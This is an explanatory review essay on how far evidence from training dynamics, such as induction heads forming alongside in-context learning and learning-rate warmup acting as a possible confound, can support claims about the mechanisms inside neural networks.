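# Confounds and limits of developmental evidence in mechanistic interpretability

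## What developmental evidence is and why researchers want it

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to find out which internal components of a neural network produce its behaviour, and how. Developers design the procedure that trains the network by adjusting a very large set of numbers, but they do not write the components by hand and mostly do not understand how the resulting system works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and then testing the guess.

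Most mechanistic interpretability research studies a network after its training has ended. Developmental evidence about a network's mechanism comes from how its structures and abilities change during training. Researchers usually see a structure appear inside the network at about the same time as an ability appears in its output, and infer that the structure produces the ability. This inference is sometimes right, but something else may have caused both to appear, and much of the difficulty lies in telling these cases apart.

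### How a network trains

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. What it computes depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, and these start out random. At each training step the training program feeds in some text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that really came next. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, the update at step $t$ is

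$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which has a minus sign in front of it because it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales each update, and it has the subscript $t$ because developers usually vary it over training. Many begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak.

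A run is one training of one network, from its random initial weights to the last step. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and sometimes the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds show how much of the outcome was due to chance. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Developmental evidence depends on checkpoints because training keeps changing the weights, and earlier versions are lost unless someone saves them.

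Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with several attention heads in each. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and the earlier ones, and moves information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. Researchers can read these attention weights directly, which makes heads convenient to study. A circuit, or mechanism, is the set of components and connections that computes a given behaviour. It may involve a few heads or many components.

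### The induction head

Suppose a model reads the tokens "plum seven harbour plum". Nothing about English suggests what comes next, but a model with an induction head will give "seven" a higher probability because "seven" followed "plum" earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In ordinary text, the same rule makes a model that has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" more likely to continue with "sat on the mat".

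This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position holding "seven" also carries the information "comes after plum". The later head, which is the induction head proper, attends from the second "plum" to the position with the matching record and raises the probability of the token there. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because a head working alone compares the current token with the token at each earlier position and has no information about what preceded that earlier token.

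This wiring is hard to verify weight by weight in large networks, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying).

The prefix-matching score measures the first of these properties. Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times. At each token in a repeat, they record how much attention the head gives to the token right after each earlier occurrence of the current one. In the example above, that is the attention from the second "plum" back to "seven". The score is the average of these attention weights, averaged again over ten sequences. Random tokens matter because they leave no plausible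 next words for a head to favour.

The score measures only where a head attends, so copying has to be tested separately. Heads also fall along a continuum, so any claim that "induction heads formed at step 3,000" depends on the score threshold researchers choose. The test needs only a set of weights, so researchers can run it on every checkpoint and plot each head's score against training time, which gives them raw developmental evidence.

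### One finished network, many explanations

Researchers study a network's training history partly because the finished network may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and gives 0 otherwise.

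There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logic gates. One way is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Another is to compute "A and not B" and "B and not A", and output 1 when either is true. Researchers want to know which method the network learned and where in the network it happens.

Méloux and colleagues first listed every possible circuit in the network. They then deleted everything outside each circuit in turn to check whether it still computed XOR, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Next, they looked for ways to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates, with one gate per neuron and each gate's value matching its neuron's activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

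They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that might carry out each one. They tested each match causally, by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and checking whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed with a perfect score, and there were 159 distinct ways of placing them in the network.

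As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest circuit did not leave a single explanation either.

These are toy examples, and nobody has shown that a language model is ambiguous to the same degree. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. The ambiguity is a problem for anyone who claims that a particular circuit is *the* reason for a behaviour. It may not matter to an engineer who only needs an explanation good enough to predict and control the network, even if a rival explanation would work equally well.

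Méloux and colleagues do not propose training history as the remedy, but others hope it can help, because explanations that fit the same finished network may imply different training histories. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, gives an example in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Words that are close in a syntax tree have similar representations inside a language model, and some researchers conclude that the model treats sentences hierarchically, grouping words into phrases. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", the model may link "football" and "match" merely because the two words often occur together, unlike "uncle" and "football".

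Early checkpoints help to separate the two readings. Models learn short-range relations first, and they learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases. The first finding would not help much by itself, since frequent word pairs should come early under either reading. The second favours hierarchy, though Saphra claims only that it allows more confidence.

It is less clear whether training history could help researchers choose among the XOR network's 85 circuits. The network has eighteen connections, so the circuits must overlap, and watching them form would probably leave many of them equally well supported.

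A model's training history might also show why an ability developed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the head formed.

### Saphra's case against studying only final models

Saphra uses the term "interpretability creationism" for interpreting a trained network as though it had been created in its final form, which she admits to having done herself. She argues that explanations of networks that ignore training are likely to be just-so stories, like the one Europeans told for centuries about the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. They believed that the bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a gracious host, honoured to have such a guest. What they saw at the nest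 was compatible with that story, and it takes some thought about how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved to see that the host is being tricked.

She also uses examples from evolution to show how a conspicuous structure can fail to do the job it appears to do. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, left over from a time when it had a use. It may be a side effect of the process that produced it, as she takes junk DNA to be. Or it may have mattered mainly as a precondition for something later, just as light sensing had to come before the complex eye.

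Saphra gave an example in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. In networks that classify images, single neurons often respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers stopped such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, so finding these neurons in a trained network doesn't show that the network needs them. Saphra distinguishes *how* a model works from *why* it works that way, and she thinks the why matters more for predicting what a model will do in future.

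Interpretability researchers also run experiments on the finished model, deleting a component or altering its activity and measuring the effect. Saphra argues that the results can mislead. The intervention puts the network into a state that did not occur in training, so it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role. Removing a vestigial structure may also do damage because the rest of the network has become entangled with it. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a later essay on her site, she adds that a component may look unimportant at the end even though the network could not have reached its final state without it, much as webbing served for gliding before there were wings. Saphra does not estimate how often these problems occur.

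Her own research supplied a smaller but better documented example. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, and the models fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that runs were getting trapped in different regions of the loss surface. They could not confirm this from the final models, because one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would catch up later, so they examined the checkpoints. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supports trapping, although some other models crossed over to the better cluster.

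In The Gradient, Saphra makes the modest request that researchers run whatever analysis they have on several earlier checkpoints as well as the last. She accepts that some claims need no evidence from earlier in training, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates in the presence of a certain property. She also argues that observation is not enough to establish a cause ("Causal claims require interventions!") and adds that this may apply to existing claims about training dynamics too.

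### A grid of evidence

In the later essay, Saphra sorts evidence for a link between a structure and an ability into three types. Observational evidence comes from noting what is there, correlational evidence from natural variation across a population of models, and causal evidence from intervening on the structure. Each type can concern either a finished model (she says "atemporal") or a model's development, which makes six categories.

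| | Finished model | Across development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The model has both the structure and the ability. | The two appear in a telling order, or together, during training. |
| Correlational | Among many models, those with more of the structure have more of the ability. | Among many runs, those that form the structure earlier gain the ability earlier. |
| Causal | Removing the structure from the trained model harms the ability. | Blocking or hastening the structure during training blocks or hastens the ability. |

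Her example is the egg of the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird. Each prinia lays eggs with its own swirls, speckles and colouring. European scientists studied only the finished eggs and decided that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton instead proposed that the markings let a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in prinia nests.

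The evidence that later accumulated for Swynnerton's idea is of several kinds. Species that brood parasites favour as hosts have more individual markings than other nesting birds do, which is a correlation among finished products. Egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where brood parasitism has a long history, than in Europe, where its history is shorter, or in North America, which Saphra describes as having no obligate brood parasites. She treats each continent as a checkpoint in the arms race between parasite and host, and classes the comparison as developmental observation. Her example of developmental causal evidence is that a host species gradually loses its intricate markings over the generations after it spreads to an island without parasites.

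The fit is imperfect. Bird populations on different continents are separate lineages, not stages of a single one, and an island differs from the mainland in more than its lack of cuckoos, so the natural experiment is weaker than a deliberate one. Two cells have no bird example. For causal evidence about a finished product, Saphra offers only a case from language models, where pruning the attention heads that track syntax hurt performance more than pruning others. A bird version might place altered eggs in present-day nests and count how many the hosts throw out. She gives no example of developmental correlation, so the table's entry for it is based on her definitions.

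Networks have one advantage over birds in that researchers can produce random variation just by changing the seed. Correlations are stronger evidence when the variation behind them is random, which is why geneticists like to study adopted children.

Simultaneous change during training belongs in the top right-hand cell. Olsson and colleagues found that prefix-matching scores jumped in the same stretch of training as in-context learning (a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change of weights). The finding was developmental because they followed networks through time, but only observational because they altered nothing for that comparison. They call it correlational in the everyday sense that two curves move together, whereas Saphra's term requires a population of models that vary in how much of the structure they have.

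Saphra gives such observations more weight than an examination of the final model. This is reasonable because a structure that forms well after an ability cannot have first produced it, so timing can rule out some candidate structures. But timing cannot distinguish between candidates that form at the same time, or show whether a structure produced the ability or a common cause produced both.

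## The argument from simultaneous change to mechanism

Researchers who watch a structure and an ability appear together often conclude that the finished network uses the structure to perform the ability. That conclusion depends on five premises, some much safer than others:

1. The structure and the ability change in the same window of training.
2. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this.
3. No common cause explains both changes.
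4. So the structure's formation produced the ability.
5. What produced the ability then still implements it in the finished network.

The fourth is an inference from the first three, and it depends on the direction of influence. The model might instead gain the ability by other means, which could make the structure more useful, so that training then builds it. Researchers usually address this by explaining how the structure would produce the ability. This is easy for induction heads because text often repeats itself, so when "plum" appears again, copying whatever followed it last time improves the prediction.

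The fifth premise is about the period after the ability appears. Training continues, and it can replace one mechanism with another while the ability stays the same or improves.

### What Olsson and colleagues observed

The first of Olsson and colleagues' six arguments about induction heads provides evidence for most of these steps, although they do not set out their reasoning this way. They followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

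They first had to decide what to count as in-context learning. Many researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt shows a model several worked examples of a task and the model then does a new one. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts text when it has more earlier text to go on. Their in-context learning score is

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ is the model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and $L_{500}$ is its average loss on the 500th. (Their formal definition subtracts the other way round, which only flips the sign. In the order shown here, a higher score means more in-context learning.) The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats. A score of 0.4 nats therefore means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times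 the probability it gives the correct 50th.

Early in training the score was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a small bump, where it fell visibly faster than just before or after. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities would not visibly change it, so the bump suggests a widespread change in behaviour. Olsson and colleagues call the whole transition a phase change.

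One-layer models cannot form ordinary induction heads, and unlike the deeper models, they showed no bump and never developed much in-context learning. This fits the hypothesis, but Olsson and colleagues call it "pretty weak evidence" by itself because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

They also looked at which predictions changed, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the phase change, a model was better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model predicted it again. Copying would cause this mistake, but a general improvement in the model's use of context would not obviously do so. Although this is only one passage, the mistake is good evidence that copying began in the window. It does not show how much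 of the rise in the score came from copying.

### How far the observations support the first four premises

The shared window is well documented in the small models because Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each. The larger models have only about 15 each, so two changes that look simultaneous may have happened one after the other. For example, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction heads and attention sinks (heads that attend mostly to the start of the text) seem to emerge together at 6 billion tokens in the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. But the paper warns that finer checkpoints might show two separate transitions.

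Chance is the easiest explanation to dismiss. In the large models, the window covers perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of training. If two unrelated changes could each fall anywhere in a run, they would rarely land in the same small stretch, and almost never in dozens of models. Coincidence is more likely than this suggests, because many structures form early and most of these models saw the same tokens in the same order. But Olsson and colleagues still seem right to call pure chance highly improbable.

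Ruling out a common cause is harder. Olsson and colleagues report that the window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings. They also trained some small models only on books from the internet, and the phase change looked the same, so the choice of training text is probably not the cause. But they acknowledge that models may gain a general ability to combine layers at this point, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together.

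The inference that induction heads produced the ability is most secure in a network small enough for researchers to track everything that changes. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer whose training can be described by changes in just 19 numbers. Three of them grow much larger than the rest and together form an induction head, and the loss drops as they grow. When the researchers retrained the network with only those three free to change, the induction head still emerged, slightly sooner, so the other 16 did not need to change. Researchers can't track every change this way in a language model because it has far too many changing parts.

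### How Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for two claims, that induction heads do some of a model's in-context learning and that they do most of it. They graded each claim separately for three groups of models, because ordinary transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately and make the effect of any one head harder to isolate. Some of their small models had only attention. These are the overall grades, based on all six arguments:

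| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal grades depend on other experiments, mainly ones that removed heads from small trained models. Olsson and colleagues gave the evidence from simultaneous change alone the same grade, "Medium, Correlational", for both claims in all three groups.

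That seems generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" notes that over 75 per cent of the final score forms in the window, and that one might "naively" credit all of it to induction heads. But if another mechanism also formed in the window and produced half of that gain, the curves could look the same, so the timing is consistent with either a large or a modest contribution from induction heads.

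Their cautions concern different premises of the argument. The sparse checkpoints weaken the claim that the changes were simultaneous, and a shared underlying change in the network could have caused them all. They also warn that a steady score after the window does not mean that the mechanisms behind it stayed the same. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024) accept that the evidence for induction heads is robust, but call it an "interesting coincidence" that the heads form at the same time as the phase change.

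### Does the early mechanism survive to the end?

The warning about the steady score affects the fifth premise because the score is the difference between two losses, and both can fall while the difference stays the same. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.5 nats at token 50 and 3.1 at token 500 just after the phase change, and 2.5 and 2.1 by the end of training. The score is 0.4 both times. But by the end the model has already made the easy improvements, and the 0.4-nat difference may then require mechanisms that did not exist earlier.

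Comparing models gives another reason to distrust the flat line. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters end with roughly the same score, though the larger model predicts better at every position. It gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before either of the positions the score compares. Olsson and colleagues tried other pairs of positions and the score still varied little between models. They do not know why. They conclude that their case is "more solid" at the transition than at the end of training, since much could change in between.

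Later research supports this caution, at least for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot accuracy in the finished Pythia models depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. These heads appear only around step 16,000 of 143,000, but few-shot accuracy starts to rise around step 1,000, when induction heads appear. Someone judging by timing alone would therefore credit induction heads.

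The answer is different for the score that Olsson and colleagues used, which Yin and Steinhardt prefer to call "token-loss difference". In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in two fully trained 3-billion-parameter models with unusual designs, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text, while function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks. So induction heads may well still produce the effect that Olsson and colleagues measured, even if they are not the main mechanism of what most people call in-context learning.

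A structure can also decay. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters). The score reached 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens.

A task about names gives a clearer example of a changing mechanism. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models go through an early period in which they prefer "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7 per cent of the time, worse than chance, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. The dip appeared in all nine further runs they checked, which varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights.

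Dahiya and Blondin found heads that copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, into the prediction. When they replaced each head's output with its average on prompts that did not repeat a name, the model's preference shifted towards the correct name. In the finished model, another head lowers the score for the repeated name. At the low point this head barely functioned, giving less than 1 per cent of its attention to the repeated mention. Transplanting its finished weights into the early checkpoint produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement the model would show by the end of training, depending on the model's size.

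They also replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with random values and measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged over many such prompts. At the low point, the replacement raised this difference from −0.75 to +0.17, so damaging the model improved its performance. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.34.

The effect of the same intervention reversed between two checkpoints of one run, so an experiment at either checkpoint would have been a poor guide to its effect at the other. The fifth premise therefore needs evidence from the finished model, however good the evidence from the transition is. The reversal does not show that another mechanism later replaced the one that first produced the correct answer. The head that suppresses the repeated name grew stronger as the model recovered, and the finished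 model still uses it.

### Why timing is better at refuting than confirming

If a network clearly acquires an ability before a structure forms, it did not need the structure to acquire that ability. Seeing the two appear together is much weaker evidence that it did, because many other explanations predict the same timing.

Bayes' rule makes the difference easier to see. Take two hypotheses, that the structure produced the ability and that a common cause produced both. After seeing them arrive together, the odds between the hypotheses are

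$$\frac{P(\text{produced} \mid \text{together})}{P(\text{common cause} \mid \text{together})} = \frac{P(\text{together} \mid \text{produced})}{P(\text{together} \mid \text{common cause})} \times \frac{P(\text{produced})}{P(\text{common cause})}$$

The changes are likely to coincide under both hypotheses, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1. Someone who thought direct production three times as likely as a common cause should still think so after seeing them coincide. The observation counts heavily against chance, because the changes would be unlikely to coincide by chance alone.

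Olsson and colleagues' models already had some in-context learning before the phase change, though less than a quarter of the final amount if over 75 per cent formed during the change. Induction heads could not have produced this early part because they had not yet formed. This barely weakens the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning, but it would count against a claim that they produce all of it.

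Timing evidence against a mechanism also has limits. Because heads fall along a continuum, a weak version of the structure may already be at work below the threshold researchers chose. And a structure that did not first produce an ability may still be necessary for it in the finished network. Few-shot accuracy in Pythia was rising long before function-vector heads appeared, so these heads could not have started the rise. But ruling them out as the finished model's mechanism would have been a mistake.

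*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests the hypothesis that previous-token heads, the earlier of the two heads in an induction circuit, form before a model can copy repeated sequences of random tokens. The paper stated in advance that the opposite order in any model family would count against the hypothesis, and no family showed that order. In Pythia, at about 1 billion training tokens, previous-token scores had reached 0.37, roughly ten times their starting level, while repetition improved the model's predictions by only 0.02 nats. By the next checkpoint the improvement was 9.7 nats. In OLMo-2, from another open family, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not copy at all, and copying had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion.

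A test that could have failed is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but most of the evidence in this area consists of such patterns. Barez and colleagues observe that in nearly all demonstrations linking internal changes to behavioural changes, researchers analysed the finished mechanism first and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. Still, any structure that forms early enough would have passed this test. The reason to single out previous-token heads is that researchers already know how induction heads use their output. The test also can't show whether induction heads come before copying, because both rose sharply between the same two Pythia checkpoints.

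Developmental evidence can also count against a proposed mechanism, when an ability develops without the structure thought to cause it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models whose training ignored the loss on any token that an induction circuit could have predicted, which removed most of the pressure to copy. The models formed fewer and weaker induction heads and had no phase change, but they could still learn tasks from examples when the answer was not in the prompt. This is evidence against the view that in-context learning in general begins at the phase change. It does not prove that such tasks need no induction heads, since some remained.

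### What repeated confirmation adds

A single coincidence in training proves little, but many together might prove more. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that AI research too often treats models as fixed artifacts and patches their faults after training. It calls for a science that explains why training produces a behaviour and can eventually predict that behaviour before the run ends. It also points out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the result would hold for another seed or a larger version.

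Their remedy is to check a link between mechanism and behaviour throughout training and across different settings. When an association passes this check, they write, "we can be confident in the link". They call induction heads a success story and contrast them with the single-class neurons in Saphra's example, which later research explained as left over from early training.

Repeated training runs support some premises of the argument more than others. They help most to rule out chance, especially when the runs use different seeds, as the nine extra runs of the name task did. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, which is a real gap in their evidence because the results might vary between runs.

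Checking throughout training can also support the claim that the early mechanism survives, if researchers test whether the ability still depends on the structure and not just whether the structure is still there. Even in the successful case of induction heads, the evidence is mixed. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that later findings have "complicated" the link to few-shot learning, and cite Yin and Steinhardt as showing that models rely less on induction heads as they memorize tasks in their weights. Yin and Steinhardt themselves suggest instead that function-vector heads, many of which begin as induction heads, take over because they work better. Under either explanation, confirming the association at many points in training would not establish that induction heads remain the main mechanism for few-shot learning.

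The claim may also be safer if it describes the general mechanism rather than specific components. Biderman and colleagues cite research by Tigges and others, who followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the general mechanism stayed consistent while the components carrying it out changed considerably. A model could therefore still solve a task by copying even if head 5 in layer 8 no longer does the copying.

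Repeated observation does less to support the inference that the structure produced the ability, and Biderman and colleagues' confidence seems to rest a good deal on experiments. In one study they cite, researchers changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure and found that this affected its later breakthrough in grammar.

Repeating training runs helps least in ruling out a common cause, unless the new runs vary the suspected cause. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained only on books are useful because the phase change still occurred when the training text was different. But if every run begins with a learning-rate warmup, more runs will reproduce the simultaneous changes without showing whether the warmup contributed to them.

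## Learning-rate warmup and schedules as a hidden cause

Warmup usually ends early in training, when many of a model's structures form. If warmup determines when those structures can form, several may appear together even though none causes the others.

### What the usual schedules do

In a linear warmup lasting $T_w$ steps, the learning rate rises by the same amount at each step:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{peak}}\,\frac{t}{T_w} \qquad (t \le T_w)$$

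Many developers then use cosine decay, in which the rate falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again towards the last step $T$:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\min}\right)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi (t - T_w)}{T - T_w}\right)$$

The main alternative is warmup-stable-decay. After the warmup, the rate stays at its peak until some step $T_d$ and then falls, often in a straight line to zero:

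$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\text{peak}} & T_w < t \le T_d \\[4pt] \eta_{\text{peak}}\,\dfrac{T - t}{T - T_d} & T_d < t \le T \end{cases}$$

A model with a single weight shows what a higher or lower rate does. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, so the best value of the weight $\theta$ is 0 and $h$ measures how steeply the loss curves around it. The training program estimates the gradient from a small batch of text, which adds a random error $\xi_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The update is then

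$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

Each step closes a fraction $\eta h$ of the distance to the best value, so doubling the rate doubles the speed of learning. But random errors keep pushing the weight away from that value. Once the weight is only fluctuating around it, the average loss exceeds the minimum by $\eta\sigma^2 / (2(2 - \eta h))$, which is about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ when $\eta h$ is small. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore removes about nine tenths of the excess loss but makes learning ten times slower. If the rate exceeds $2/h$, each step overshoots the best value and leaves the weight further from it than before.

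### Why developers use warmup

A real network's loss curves in many directions, and the steepest curvature (its "sharpness") sets a similar limit on the learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, varied the warmup across simple networks, image classifiers and transformers. They found that by far the main benefit of warmup is that the network can tolerate a higher peak rate. When the rising rate crosses the limit, the loss jumps, the weights move to a flatter region and training stabilizes. For a given peak rate, a longer warmup improved the result only slightly.

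*Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) found that a 124-million-parameter language model trained without warmup learned faster at first than one trained with warmup, but soon fell behind and never caught up. The paper attributes this partly to Adam, the optimizer that most language models use, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients and makes the first few updates too large. The early updates are also large compared with the small initial weights. And at the start, different texts produce very similar gradients, so the network's internal representations all change quickly in the same direction. Modifying the optimizer to address these problems removed much or all of the need for warmup.

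Warmup has effects that last to the end of a run, and it can also produce abrupt events. In some of Kalra and Barkeshli's networks, a longer warmup made the jumps in loss later and smaller, which shows that the length of the warmup can determine when an abrupt change happens. These jumps are brief rises in loss, so on a good plot they should be easy to distinguish from the formation of induction heads, when the loss falls faster than usual.

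### Where Pythia's warmup ends

The Pythia models make a good worked example because their settings are public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, report that every model trained on 2,097,152 tokens per step, and the configuration files specify 143,000 steps with warmup over the first 1 per cent. The warmup therefore ends at step 1,430, after

$$1{,}430 \times 2{,}097{,}152 \approx 3.0 \text{ billion tokens}$$

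This falls within the 2.5 to 5 billion token window in which Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in their models. Pythia's induction heads appear slightly earlier, around step 1,000 according to Yin and Steinhardt, when the learning rate had reached only 70 per cent of its peak.

The overlap shows only that warmup could be a confound. Many changes happen early in training, so the end of a short warmup was likely to fall near some of them anyway. The two sets of models also had different schedules, so timing in one set is weak evidence about the cause of an event in the other.

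The table below measures Pythia's progress through early training in several ways. The last column gives the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, expressed as the equivalent number of steps at the peak rate. This sum is a rough measure of how far the updates could have moved the weights.

| Step | Tokens | Learning rate, share of peak | Accumulated learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 million | 1% | 0.1 |
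| 256 | 537 million | 18% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 70% | 350 |
| 1,430 | 3.0 billion | 100% | 715 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | about 100% | 1,285 |

The first 16 steps together amount to about a tenth of one step at the full learning rate. If a network hardly changes during them, the reason may just be that the low learning rate has hardly moved its weights.

### Four phases that overlap with the warmup

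Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, ran into this problem with the same suite. They wanted to know whether models that differ only in their seeds become more alike as they train. For a given context $s$, they took two such models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and compared the probabilities each gave to every possible next token:

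$$\text{conv}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[-\sum_{x} p_\theta(x \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid s)}{p_{\theta'}(x \mid s)}\right]$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more agreement. The score is an average over 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

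Until about step 16, the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and their agreement with each other barely changed. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions became much more alike because all of them were learning how common each token is regardless of context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, their predictions diverged as the models began to use context differently. After that, the predictions slowly converged again, although those of the smallest models mostly did not. The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting text even while their predictions diverged.

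The last of these turning points coincides with a rise in in-context learning, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilize training. This inference rests on simultaneous changes, and the learning-rate schedule confounds it because the first two phases and most of the third took place during warmup. Fehlauer and colleagues think the small learning rate may explain why so little happened in the first phase, and they list warmup as a limitation that "may introduce artifacts" in how they interpret the phases.

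The warmup could easily affect when each phase began and how sharp it looked, but it is harder to see how it could make models learn token frequencies before context, since frequencies are simpler to learn at any learning rate. The claim about induction heads is the most vulnerable to this confound because it depends on when a turning point occurred, and that turning point falls between the same two saved checkpoints as the end of the warmup.

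### Why it is not enough that nothing changed on the day

Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change coincided with the phase change, but they acknowledge in their paper's technical details that the learning-rate warmup overlapped with part of it in their small models. The warmup covered the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change ran from about 1 to 3 billion.

A second overlap concerns the two largest models, with 24 and 40 layers. Their training schedule increased the number of tokens per step at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, possibly close to the start of the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window, and the main text doesn't rule out batch size as a cause. This increase can't be the general explanation, since smaller models without it went through the same phase change.

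Even if nothing had overlapped, the check would miss an important case, in which the schedule affects when an event happens but doesn't change at that time. Suppose a structure forms once the accumulated learning rate reaches the equivalent of 1,500 steps at the peak rate. With no warmup, it forms at step 1,500. A linear warmup of 1,430 steps contributes half as much as the same number of steps at the peak rate, so the structure forms at step 2,215 instead. By then the warmup has been over for nearly 800 steps and the learning rate is almost flat. Someone looking for a scheduled change at step 2,215 would find none and wrongly conclude that the schedule had nothing to do with the timing.

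In Olsson and colleagues' training runs, weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, dropped at about 5 billion tokens, and the loss curves of all the small models deviated slightly at exactly that point. Comparing the timing of the two changes makes an immediate effect like this easy to find, but a delayed or cumulative effect is harder to find this way.

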